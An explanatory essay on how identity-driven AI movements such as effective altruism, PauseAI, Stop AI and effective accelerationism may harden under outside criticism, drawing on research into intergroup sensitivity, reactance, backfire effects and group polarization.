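# How identity-driven technology movements harden under outside criticism, and what follows

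## What are identity-driven technology movements, and what does it mean for one to harden?

An identity-driven technology movement is a network of people for whom a view about a technology is part of who they are. It has its own vocabulary, meeting places and heroes, much as a religious or political movement does. Several have formed around artificial intelligence, including some that want companies to stop building more powerful systems and others that want them to build faster. A movement hardens when it shifts toward more extreme views, less internal disagreement, stricter boundaries or harsher tactics. Members can feel an attack on their view as an attack on themselves, so criticism meant to change their minds may harden the movement instead. Outside criticism can also moderate a movement or leave it unchanged.

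A lobby can share a movement's goals without being a movement. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI. It received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and a lobby cannot survive without donors. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, also opposes anyone who would slow AI down, but people join it by adding "e/acc" to their names on social media, and nobody pays them to. Leading the Future can leave an insult to its press office, but an insult to e/acc is personal for people who have made the label part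 of their names.

Professions and fan bases don't meet the definition, for other reasons. Machine-learning engineers have jargon and conferences, but an engineer can think AI is dangerous or trivial and still be an engineer. Fans of a chatbot love a product, but they don't need an opinion on what society should do about the technology behind it. One person can be all of these at once.

### The subcultures around AI

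The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. They hold that people can learn to reason better, mainly by watching for known biases and putting probabilities on their beliefs. Many of them concluded early that an AI much smarter than humans could wipe humanity out. Nobody has a good count of them. The best proxy is probably the readership of Astral Codex Ten, a blog close to the community. *ACX Survey Results 2025* drew on answers from 5,975 people. That figure is only a rough, order-of-magnitude guide, because many of the blog's readers would not call themselves rationalists and plenty of rationalists skip surveys.

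Effective altruism, or EA, asks how a person can do the most good per unit of money or time. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. EA's members are mostly male, white, left-leaning and highly educated, with an average age of about 32. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, publishes the best figures on its size. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) counted 58,000 people who explored EA through the centre's programs in 2025, 10,000 who took an active part and 4,900 who began to act on its principles in a substantial way. The largest number includes people who only viewed three pages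 of a website. The smallest is closer to what most people mean by a member, and it includes the 2,943 people who attended an EA Global conference that year.

EA only partly fits the definition of a technology movement, because someone can fund malaria nets, never think about AI, and still be fully accepted as a member. About 1,850 people answered the 2024 EA Survey. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that around 70% rated the risks of AI a top or near-top priority, and that just as many said the same of global health and poverty.

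The pause movement wants to halt or ban the development of more powerful AI. Joep Meindertsma founded its largest organization, PauseAI, in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, writes that PauseAI's name came from an open letter published two months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is now PauseAI's largest single funder. Holly Elmore leads a separate American organization, PauseAI US. A smaller group, Stop AI, began in 2024 and favors direct action. PauseAI counts more than 2,000 members on its Discord chat server but only about a hundred volunteers, and the volunteer count is a better measure of how many people do the work. Crowds at protests have also been small. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a British organizer's account, reports that the chapter's biggest protest had once drawn fewer than 50 people, and that a year later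 the chapter had helped run the largest AI protest anywhere.

Effective accelerationism began online in 2022. Its adherents want AI built as fast as possible, see technological growth as the main source of human flourishing, and regard people who would slow AI down as the real danger. The movement has no membership list or census, so its size can only be guessed. Anyone can adopt or drop the label in a few seconds.

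A group of academic critics opposes all of these movements. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for what they see as a single bundle of ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority). Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes the critics as "a small community of scholars and journalists". The acronym leaves out effective accelerationism, but Maréchal also attacks that movement's idea that building superhuman AI as quickly as possible is a moral duty. These critics think that people who fear such a machine and people who long for it both make the mistake of believing in it. The critics have their own vocabulary and heroes, and some of them may well fit the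 definition of a movement too.

The groups overlap but are sometimes in conflict. In November 2026, Gates (2026) posted *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, an appeal for money for protest groups, on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, two sites that share many readers. Yet many effective altruists work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, and one of Stop AI's founders held a hunger strike outside one of these labs, Anthropic. People can also share the beliefs but refuse the identity. Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to EA, but Scribner (2026) points out in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that neither Dario Amodei nor Daniela Amodei, who run the company, has identified as an effective altruist.

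Most people who worry about AI belong to none of these groups, and their worry is an opinion rather than part of their identity. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans, which would be more than 150 million adults, saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people attended the rally that same month. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) explains the gap by saying that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue is not yet extremely important to them.

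Older organizations have begun to act on that opinion. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did PauseAI. The partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, on October 20, 2026, included National Nurses United, the Women's March and the consumer group Public Citizen. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered one of that day's protests. A nurse who walks out over AI already has a union and a profession to be loyal to, so theories about threatened identity may explain little about that nurse.

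### Argument, stigma and sanction

Outside criticism is argument, stigma or sanction directed at a movement by people its members don't consider part of it. Because this depends on the members' view, a critic's status can change even if their opinion doesn't. For example, a PauseAI volunteer who calls the group too timid is an internal critic, but may well become an outside critic after leaving for a rival group.

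An argument against a movement gives reasons why it is wrong. For example, Trump administration officials argued in 2026 that the safety worldview of effective altruists would leave America behind China in AI. The movement's members can answer such an argument with evidence or concede it.

Stigma discredits people for belonging to a movement, whatever their arguments. Maréchal writes of a "cult of AI" and calls its believers "kooks". Evidence about AI cannot rebut such insults. Members can leave, keep quiet about belonging, or adopt the insult with pride. Maréchal also gives reasons for the criticism, including that these beliefs now steer investments worth trillions of dollars. One essay can therefore contain both stigma and reasoned criticism, which makes it hard to tell afterward which one its targets reacted to.

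A sanction is a penalty from outside the movement. After police arrested Guido Reichstadter, a cofounder of Stop AI, a judge barred him from OpenAI's premises, and in December 2025 he went to San Francisco County Jail for allegedly violating the order. Sanctions change the consequences of membership, even for people whom arguments and insults would not affect.

### Four scales of hardening

"Hardening" is a loose word until someone says what to measure. Four scales cover most of what people mean by it.

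Extremity of belief is the distance between members' average answer to a question and some reference point, and the result depends heavily on which reference point is used. The EA Survey provides a rough measure. Its respondents have given AI risk steadily higher priority since the question first appeared. Effective altruists have therefore become more extreme about AI relative to the middle of the rating scale, but they may not have become more extreme relative to public opinion, because the public has also grown more worried.

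Spread of opinion is how much members disagree, and we can measure it with the standard deviation of their answers. Two questions can have nearly the same average answer but different spreads. Respondents to the EA Survey rated biosecurity only slightly above animal welfare, but their ratings of animal welfare varied far more, with many people putting it at the top and many others well down the list. If members' answers to a question like that became much more alike, the movement would have hardened, even if the average stayed the same.

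How strict a movement's boundaries are depends on who may join, who must leave and for what. Researchers can measure this by counting expulsions and bans, or by recording what newcomers must do to join. Li and colleagues report that attendance at EA Global rose 28% in 2025 with no change in the admissions bar, so this boundary, at least, did not become stricter.

Tactics range in harshness from letters to legislators, through lawful protest and civil disobedience, to sabotage and violence. A researcher can sort each year's actions into these categories and see whether the mix shifts toward the harsher ones. Some actions, such as hunger strikes, are hard to classify because they are drastic but harm only the striker. Whoever does the coding should decide where these belong before looking at the data.

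A movement can harden on one scale while staying the same or softening on others. Stop AI's founders, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, had both been involved in PauseAI, where they pushed for illegal civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Elmore also said that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid any association with extreme views. Judging hardening by expulsions alone would therefore suggest that PauseAI was becoming more extreme, when it was enforcing strict boundaries to keep its tactics mild.

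The result also depends on whether one measures the organization or the whole movement. PauseAI's tactics were milder without the two men, but the pause movement had gained a radical flank, a part with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest.

### Changed minds and changed membership

A group's average can shift because members change their minds or because the membership changes. Suppose a hundred members rate the danger of AI from 0 to 10, and half answer 8 and half answer 4. The average is 6. If thirty of the people who answered 4 quit, the average among the remaining seventy is about 6.9, and the standard deviation falls from 2 to about 1.8. Selective exit, the departure of a group's moderates, has made the group more extreme and more uniform without anyone changing their mind.

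If a movement's average view shifts between two surveys of its current members, researchers can't tell whether members changed their minds or those who disagreed left. To separate these explanations, they have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave, who are the hardest to find. This problem affects the one good series of surveys on effective altruism. Ballan reports that more engaged members rate AI risk higher, and that engagement predicts people's priorities far better than demographics do. Deep involvement may persuade people that AI is dangerous, or people who doubt it may lose interest and become less involved. Either could produce the same trend in the averages.

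Recruitment can have the opposite effect. The number of people exploring EA through the centre's programs grew about 25% in 2025, and less engaged respondents tend to put more weight on climate change and global poverty. A wave of newcomers could therefore make the movement look less worried about AI even if every existing member stayed as worried as before.

None of the four scales measures whether a movement is right. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison was uncompromising enough to publicly burn a copy of the Constitution in 1854, and he was right about slavery. A rise in extremity also doesn't have to come from group psychology. AI systems improved enormously between 2015 and 2024, and a member who grew more worried over those years may have been responding to that progress. Researchers can test this by comparing members with outsiders who saw the same news but had no identity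 at stake. If both groups moved by the same amount, the news is the more likely cause. Hardening does affect how soon a movement would notice a mistake, because a group that has lost its dissenters has fewer people to point one out.

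## How do members react when an outsider criticizes their group?

People tend to take criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a fellow member, even when the words are identical. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. Most of the evidence for it concerns how people feel about the critic. Large experiments suggest that criticism usually doesn't make people believe more firmly in whatever the critic attacked.

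### The same words from different critics

Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, gave Australians a script of positive or negative comments about Australia and attributed it to either an Australian or a foreigner. Participants tolerated criticism from a fellow Australian surprisingly well but reacted defensively to criticism from a foreigner. University students reacted the same way to comments about university students. A further experiment suggested that this was because people saw insiders' criticisms as more legitimate and more constructive.

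In a study described in the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004), Australians read an interview in which the speaker called Australians racist toward Aborigines, intolerant of Asians and uncultured. Only 5% strongly disagreed when they thought the speaker was Australian, but half did when they thought the speaker was English. *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) tested whether Australians reacted this way because they assumed foreigners didn't know the country, by varying how much experience of Australia the foreign critics had. A foreigner who had lived and worked there for years met as much defensiveness as one who had never been there.

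The Australians' reactions depended on whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive. They gave fellow Australians the benefit of the doubt and suspected foreigners of wanting to do harm. Experience made a difference only for insiders, who got a worse reception if they lacked it. If this carries over to movements, effective altruists may be no more willing to listen to an economist who has studied their movement for five years than to one who has skimmed a magazine article, unless those years also convince them that the economist means well.

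Other researchers have found the effect in many kinds of groups. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) reports it among Black, white and Latino Americans, first in students and then in non-students. *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures* reports it across Canada, China and Japan, in an experiment that Thürmer and McCrea (2025) describe in *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism*. The effect also appears in groups created for an experiment. Tan (2016), in *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect*, sorted people into "overestimators" and "underestimators" in a dot-counting task, and they took criticism of their category better from someone who shared it.

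At least one study, *Responding to Group-Directed Criticism* (Ma, 2019), found no effect of the critic's group membership in an experiment with 457 people. In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, Thürmer and McCrea (2021) point out that most of the classic experiments had too few participants to measure this effect reliably. They ran a larger experiment, registered their predictions in advance, and found the effect again.

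In that experiment, though, bystanders who belonged to neither group also reacted differently to insider and outsider critics, and the difference was even larger among them than among members of the criticized group. This is hard to square with the usual explanation, that people reject outside criticism because it wounds their identity. It fits better with a rule of manners that people may criticize their own group but not other people's. Identity may still play some part, but an outsider who attacks effective altruists or accelerationists may annoy onlookers as well as members.

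### Ratings, time and money

Nearly all of these experiments relied on participants' ratings of how constructive the comment was, how much they agreed with it and how likable they found the critic. Participants lose nothing by giving such ratings, and *Behavioral consequences of intergroup sensitivity* (2023) calls them weak and biased predictors of what people do.

In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness* (2019), Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre set up an experiment in which defending one's group took time away from another task. They showed 118 University of Wyoming students a comment that criticized Wyoming students for a lack of culture and diversity. Half believed that another Wyoming student had written it, and half believed that the writer was a student at Colorado State, a nearby rival. Each participant then had a total of five minutes, counted down on the screen, to write a reply and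 solve as many anagrams as possible. Those who thought the critic was from Colorado State spent 129 seconds on the reply on average, compared with 90 seconds for the others, and solved 3.7 anagrams instead of 5.2.

In four more experiments, the researchers changed the groups, the competing task or the stakes. In the last two, they also had some participants first write about their group's values, to see whether this would reduce defensiveness. The times below are averages and exclude those participants.

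| Participants | Competing task | Reply to insider | Reply to outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 Wyoming students | Anagrams | 90 seconds | 129 seconds |
| 153 Konstanz students | Watching a funny cartoon | 116 seconds | 138 seconds |
| 123 Wyoming students | Anagrams, each earning a lottery ticket | 115 seconds | 123 seconds |
| 63 Wyoming students | Anagrams | 120 seconds | 160 seconds |
| 67 Wyoming students | Anagrams | 103 seconds | 122 seconds |

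The difference was statistically significant in the first two experiments, just missed significance in the fourth, and fell well short in the third and fifth. A chance at a $30 gift card seems to have been enough to get many students to work on their anagrams. Pooling all five experiments, Thürmer and colleagues estimated the effect on reply time at 0.36 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.19 to 0.54. The effect is real but modest, and every participant was a student.

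In the first experiment, participants disagreed with the comment to about the same degree whoever had made it. But 21% attacked the critic personally when the critic was an outsider, compared with 3% when the critic was a fellow student. Across the five experiments, the critic's outsider status had more than twice as large an effect on personal attacks as on agreement with the comment.

People will also pay to punish outside critics. *Beyond motivated reasoning* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2018) reports five experiments, with 787 people in total, in which participants paid to do so, excluded critics from a pool of research subjects and turned down their offers in a bargaining game. Thürmer describes one version in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Participants could deny the critic a bonus only by giving up some of their own money, and they gave up more when the critic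 was a foreigner. General dislike of foreigners doesn't explain this. *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2022), a later summary of the work, notes that neutral comments did not lead people to pay for punishment.

Writing long rebuttals doesn't count as hardening on any of the four scales, though a movement whose members spend a lot of time on them will get less of its own work done. Personal attacks on critics are closer to hardening, because they may discourage later critics, including those inside the movement.

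### When insiders lose their advantage

*Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) found that when people felt their group was under threat, an insider's criticism was no more persuasive than an outsider's. The threat made them suspicious of the insider's motives, so they lost the trust that had made an insider's criticism acceptable.

Of the findings here, this one probably matters most for hardening. Outside criticism may have little direct effect on members' beliefs, but if it makes them feel under attack, they may stop listening to colleagues who could have told them they were wrong. Internal disagreement would then fall even though the criticism had changed nobody's mind. Nobody seems to have tested this on a technology movement.

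Members also care about where an insider speaks. *Keeping it in-house* (2005) found in a series of experiments that critics who took their complaints to outsiders generally got a worse reception than those who spoke only to the group, and that people thought they did the group more damage. An effective altruist who publishes a complaint in a national newspaper could therefore expect more anger than one who posts the same complaint on the EA Forum. But the people who identified most strongly with their group agreed just as much with a critic who spoke to outsiders, and felt friendlier toward that critic. This is evidence against the idea that the most committed members are always the most defensive.

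Tan's review of earlier work adds that insider critics lose their advantage if they are new to the group or don't seem committed to it. PauseAI members may treat criticism from someone who joined last month, or who seems about to leave, as they would an outsider's.

Criticism from one's own group can hurt more than criticism from outsiders when it is about oneself. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* discusses an earlier experiment in which people received a mostly negative verdict on themselves, supposedly from their own group or from another one. They reacted more emotionally and defensively to their own group's verdict. So the intergroup sensitivity effect may not apply to members judged by their own movement.

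### What makes criticism easier to accept

Members react badly to outside criticism largely because they suspect the critic's motives, so most remedies try to reduce that suspicion. The simplest is to praise the group first. In one experiment, students at three American universities read an interview in which a speaker criticized their racial group. The analysis covered 827 of the original 1,290 participants, because the researchers excluded the rest for reasons such as rushing through the survey or failing attention checks. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the comments 3.0 for negativity when the speaker shared their race and 3.9 when the speaker didn't. When an outsider praised the group before criticizing it, the rating fell to 2.7.

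Praise may not fully remove the outsiders' disadvantage, because insiders in this experiment never began with praise. In an earlier experiment by Hornsey and others, praise helped both kinds of critic, so insiders kept their advantage. The 827 students also didn't respond to a second technique, in which outsiders criticized their own race too, although Hornsey's group had found that it worked between nationalities. A third technique, saying that the criticism applied to only part of the group, had failed even between nationalities.

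Critics can also appeal to an identity that they share with their audience. Tan's review cites evidence that outsiders do better when they say "we" instead of "they". Similarly, in experiments on climate change, American and European participants were less receptive to a Chinese critic who said that their region was doing too little than to a critic from the region itself. But they accepted the same criticism from someone across the Atlantic as readily as from someone in their own region. By this logic, effective altruists might accept criticism from a rationalist that they would resent from a politician, because many of them see rationalists as a related group.

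Another option is to let members feel good about their group before criticizing it. In Thürmer and colleagues' fourth experiment, Wyoming students who first wrote about a value that mattered to students at their university spent no longer on outsiders than on insiders. The fifth experiment did not reproduce that result on its own, though the two experiments combined still supported it. Even in the fourth, the students who had written about their values were no kinder to the outsider in their writing. Adelman and Dasgupta had more success with reminders that dissent and free speech are important, which made criticism more persuasive even under high threat. Many rationalists and effective altruists already say that they prize being proved wrong, so a critic could reasonably start by appealing to that value.

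People also react differently to criticism of their competence than to criticism of their morals. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, asked people to recall times when someone at work had criticized one or the other. Those who recalled criticism of their competence thought better of the critic, felt more motivated to improve and more often said they had changed their behavior. This was true whether or not the critic belonged to their own group. The study relies on memory, and people may remember accusations of dishonesty because they went badly. Still, the result suggests that AI safety researchers would rather hear that their forecasts are careless than that their motives are corrupt.

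Members can apparently dislike an outsider who criticizes their group and still be willing to act on the criticism. The 827 students in the experiment also said how willing they were to help with the problem the speaker had named, for example by volunteering with a group that prevents drug abuse. Neither the critic's race nor the praise significantly affected their answers. In 2015, Anna Rabinovich and Thomas Morton had even found that outsiders were better than insiders at getting people to say they would act on environmental problems, because the criticism made people worry about their group's image.

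### Reactance

The intergroup sensitivity effect depends on who is speaking. Reactance depends on what the speaker is trying to make people do. The American psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966, and *When Visual Communication Backfires* divides it into four components that follow one another:

1. A person believes that they are free to do or think something.
2. Someone threatens that freedom, whether by banning the act or by pressing the person to change their mind.
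3. The person feels an urge to get the freedom back. This urge is reactance, and it usually comes with anger and a stream of counterarguments.
4. The person tries to restore the freedom, most directly by doing the forbidden thing.

People can also restore a freedom indirectly, for example by deciding that the forbidden option is better than they had thought. In an early experiment, Brehm and colleagues told students they could choose a record to keep, then announced that one was no longer available. Students who had expected a free choice came to like the missing record more. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* adds another indirect response, disparaging whoever made the threat. Someone who saw only the insult couldn't tell whether reactance or the critic's outsider status had caused it.

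Persuasion can threaten people's freedom even when nobody bans anything. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, people value the freedom to hold an opinion, change it or avoid taking a position. Researchers usually measure the threat with a questionnaire. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 people, the items included "The message tried to make a decision for me", followed by questions about how irritated and angry viewers felt and how unfavorable their thoughts were.

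Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 20 studies with almost 5,000 participants. It supported the view that anger and counterarguments are so closely linked that researchers should treat them as a single reaction. A critic who angers a movement's members is therefore unlikely to get them to consider the argument calmly.

Giving reasons seems to soften the reaction. *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats, looked at how people respond when someone else changes their settings. Those who got an explanation scored 1.49 for anger, compared with 1.77 for those who didn't, and had fewer negative thoughts. The improvement is small, but explaining takes little effort.

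Reactance, the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom, should matter most for sanctions, such as a court order that keeps an activist away from a company's offices. An essay arguing that AI is safe threatens no freedom unless readers feel bullied into agreeing. An order from a movement's own leaders could also provoke reactance, since the theory doesn't require the threat to come from outside. But most of this evidence comes from mild messages about things like health and energy use. Someone who resents a video about sugar has much less at stake than someone facing jail, whose fear of the penalty may well outweigh the urge to defy the order.

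### Does contradiction strengthen belief?

If people restore their freedom by clinging harder to the opinion under attack, then arguing with a movement would make its beliefs more extreme. Political scientists call this a backfire effect. The idea became popular after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published *When Corrections Fail* in 2010. In one of their experiments, students read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some versions also mentioned an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read about the report agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32% of those who didn't.

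Those percentages come from only 33 conservatives. In a second experiment, Nyhan and Reifler didn't get the same result on Iraq among conservatives as a whole, but they did find a backfire when they corrected the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they recruited more than 10,100 people and tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarized topics where a backfire seemed most likely. They found no backfire, and people on average moved toward the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side.

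Alexander Coppock's work explains how political camps can respond to evidence and still stay as far apart as ever. Coppock and Andrew Guess gave people evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found that both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) extends the finding to a long series of experiments. Suppose that 80% of one group and 30% of another favor a policy, and that an argument against it lowers each figure by five points. The gap is still 50 points, so each group could easily conclude that the other never listens, even though both have moved a little.

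Those experiments mostly used neutral information, but a movement's critics are rarely neutral. Research on prejudice comes closer to real criticism because it involves telling people they have done something wrong. Wood et al. (2025), a different group of researchers, combined 91 results on confronting people about prejudice. People who were confronted showed about half a standard deviation less bias than people who were not.

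All of this is consistent with the intergroup sensitivity effect. If a member's confidence in a belief is 7 out of 10, a friend's criticism might lower it to 5 and a stranger's only to 6. The stranger is less persuasive but still leaves the member less sure than before. Thürmer and colleagues compared criticism from insiders and outsiders without a control group that read no criticism, so their experiments can't show whether outside criticism made anyone more extreme. People who cite the effect as proof that criticism hardens movements are claiming more than it can support.

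The failure to find backfire also has limits as evidence. Wood and Porter's participants mostly read short passages about checkable facts, from a source with which they had no history. Members can more easily dismiss an argument about whether a future AI will escape human control, because that can't be checked the way last year's crime rate can. Survey participants also read alone, while a member who reads a hostile essay may discuss it with friends in the movement that evening. Group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme as they talk, could then harden the member's views even if the essay itself did not. The 1950s study of a flying-saucer group whose prophecy failed is weak evidence that contradiction strengthens faith, though it is often cited as proof, because it followed one small group with no comparison. The best guess is that a single argument aimed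 at a single person persuades them slightly or not at all.

### Rejection and attachment

People can change their beliefs without changing their loyalties. Nyhan, Reifler, Wood and Porter later tested corrections of claims that Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. The corrections made his supporters' beliefs more accurate, but the supporters liked him about as much as before. A movement's members could likewise concede a point to a critic and stay just as committed.

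Members might become more committed. Nyla Branscombe, Michael Schmitt and Richard Harvey proposed the rejection-identification model in 1999, using a survey of 139 African Americans. Those who saw prejudice as a more pervasive part of their lives had lower well-being. But they also identified more strongly with other Black Americans, and stronger identification went with higher well-being, which made up for some of the harm. According to the model, people cope with being shut out by the majority by turning to those who accept them.

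A survey taken at one moment can't show whether perceived prejudice strengthens group identity, because people who already identify strongly with a group may be quicker to notice prejudice against it. Jolanda Jetten and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2001 experiment on people with body piercings, who had at least chosen what set them apart. Participants who were led to expect discrimination from the mainstream identified more with other people who had piercings.

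Attacks on a group don't always have this effect. In a preregistered experiment, 4,000 white Democrats and Republicans read about different threats to white Americans as a group. According to PsyPost's *Racial identity threats tend to generate more downstream consequences for White Democrats*, white identity rose by 3% among those who read about a loss of power and by 2% among those who read that white people enjoy unearned advantages. Among those who read the text closest to stigma, which linked white identity to white supremacism, it fell by 1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps people are reluctant to embrace an identity when someone has just tied it to something shameful. This is weak evidence that moral condemnation from a movement's critics may sometimes weaken members' attachment to it.

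Threats can also change how much people show their membership. White, Stackhouse and Argo (2017) found that people who were conscious of how they looked to others responded to a threatened identity by choosing products that displayed it. They did so only when others could see the choice, and only if they cared about seeming consistent. Social media can therefore mislead researchers who use it to study movements. If more people add "e/acc" to their names after a hostile article, they may be showing defiance without having changed their opinion of AI.

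It is also unclear how far the rejection-identification model applies to groups that people can easily leave. Turning toward one another is one of the few good responses open to Black Americans because they can't leave their group, whereas effective altruists can stop using the label. If a survey found stronger attachment among effective altruists after a scandal, the departure of less attached members could therefore explain it as well as the model could.

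## Why do like-minded people become more extreme when they talk to each other?

Group polarization occurs when a group's average opinion moves, after discussion, further in the direction it already leaned. Suppose five people rate the danger of AI from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral, and their average is 7. If the average rises to 8 after they talk, the group has polarized. If everyone instead settles on 7, they have become more alike without polarizing. Polarization here means one group moving toward one pole, as *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) points out, whereas in everyday speech it usually means two camps moving apart.

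Psychologists first noticed the effect in the early 1960s, in experiments on risk. They gave people stories about risky choices, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company that might fail, and asked how good the odds had to be before the engineer should move. After discussion, groups tended to accept worse odds than their members had accepted on average beforehand, which researchers called the "risky shift". They later found that some stories reliably made groups more cautious.

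In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the same thing happens to political attitudes. Their participants were 140 male secondary school students, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. The French students gave their views of President de Gaulle and of Americans, first alone, then as a group that had to agree, then alone again. They started out favorable to de Gaulle and became more so, while their mildly unfavorable view of Americans got worse. Moscovici and Zavalloni thought that groups polarize when the topic matters to their members. EBSCO, a reference publisher, contrasts this with earlier conformity experiments, which used tasks like matching the lengths of lines.

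The direction of the shift depends on where the group starts. Macmillan's *Group polarization* describes a 1970 experiment by David Myers and George Bishop in which discussing racial issues made a prejudiced group of high school students more prejudiced and a less prejudiced group even less prejudiced.

### Shared arguments

One explanation is that people in a like-minded group hear new arguments for what they already believe. Suppose four people each know two arguments for pausing AI and one against, a balance of +1. The arguments for are all different, but some of the arguments against overlap, so the group knows eight for and two against. Once they share these, each person has a balance of +6, even if nobody lied, bullied anyone or argued in bad faith.

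Each member has also behaved fairly sensibly, since good new arguments are a reason to change one's mind. But they mistakenly treat the group's ten arguments as a fair sample of all the arguments. There may be ten more against a pause that none of the four has heard.

If all four had already known the same three arguments, they would have learned nothing from talking and stayed at +1. Polarization from hearing new arguments should therefore slow down in an old community whose members have read the same essays, and be strongest among newcomers or when a new topic comes up.

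Now suppose two of the four oppose a pause, and each of them knows two arguments against it and one for it. If no two people know the same argument, the pool holds six on each side and everyone ends at zero. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates that used evenly split groups like this one. The two sides moved toward each other, by much more than like-minded groups usually move toward an extreme. They moved less on popular topics, as one would expect if people had already heard most of the arguments.

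### Social comparison

The other main explanation is that people care how they compare with the rest of the group. Someone who favors a one-year pause may consider that bold. If everyone else turns out to want three years, one year looks timid, and a person who wants to be at least as committed as the others will start to favor a longer pause. This can happen even if nobody gives a reason for wanting three years.

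Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis compared the two explanations in studies published from 1974 to 1982. The average correlation with the shift in opinion was about 0.75 for shared arguments and 0.44 for social comparison, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both are large for social psychology. But they come from laboratory experiments designed to bring out one mechanism or the other, so we can't use them to judge how much each contributes in a real movement, where people see each other every week and have reputations to protect.

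Researchers had argued about this for years. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur maintained that arguments alone could explain the shift. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron thought that comparing themselves with others gave people the motive to shift and that arguments made shifting easier. The evenly split groups support Burnstein and Vinokur's view, because if people mainly wanted to outdo their own side, the two halves should have moved apart. Isenberg concluded that both processes occur, usually together.

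Repetition also plays a part. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who stated their view more often became more extreme, especially in groups whose members picked up and reused each other's arguments. Because this effect doesn't require new arguments, people who make the same case to each other every day on a chat server could keep becoming more extreme long after they run out of new things to say.

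It is still hard to predict which groups will polarize, because both main theories, taken literally, imply that every like-minded group should, provided its members have different arguments or a shared ideal to live up to. But *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) notes that the effect was largely absent from a 1999 experiment, and offers a different account, in which people may disagree about one quantity while arguing about another. Suppose three activists want AI paused for 1, 5 and 9 years, because they think such pauses would have a 40%, 80% and 90% chance of preventing a disaster. Their proposals are evenly spaced in years, but they argue about the chances, and the two who want longer pauses are only 10 points apart on those. Those two find it easy to agree, form a majority, and pull the group above its starting average of 5 years. If the percentages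 had been evenly spaced too, the group would have had no reason to shift.

### Rival groups

Unlike explanations based on shared arguments or social comparison, self-categorization theory, which the psychologist John Turner developed in the 1980s, gives outsiders a central role. People who see themselves as members of a group conform to what they take to be its typical view, and they judge what is typical partly by what sets the group apart from its rivals. *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference* (Hogg, Turner and Davidson, 1990) uses the theory to predict that a group facing a risk-loving rival will become more cautious, a group facing a cautious rival will take more risks, and a group with rivals on both sides will stay where it is.

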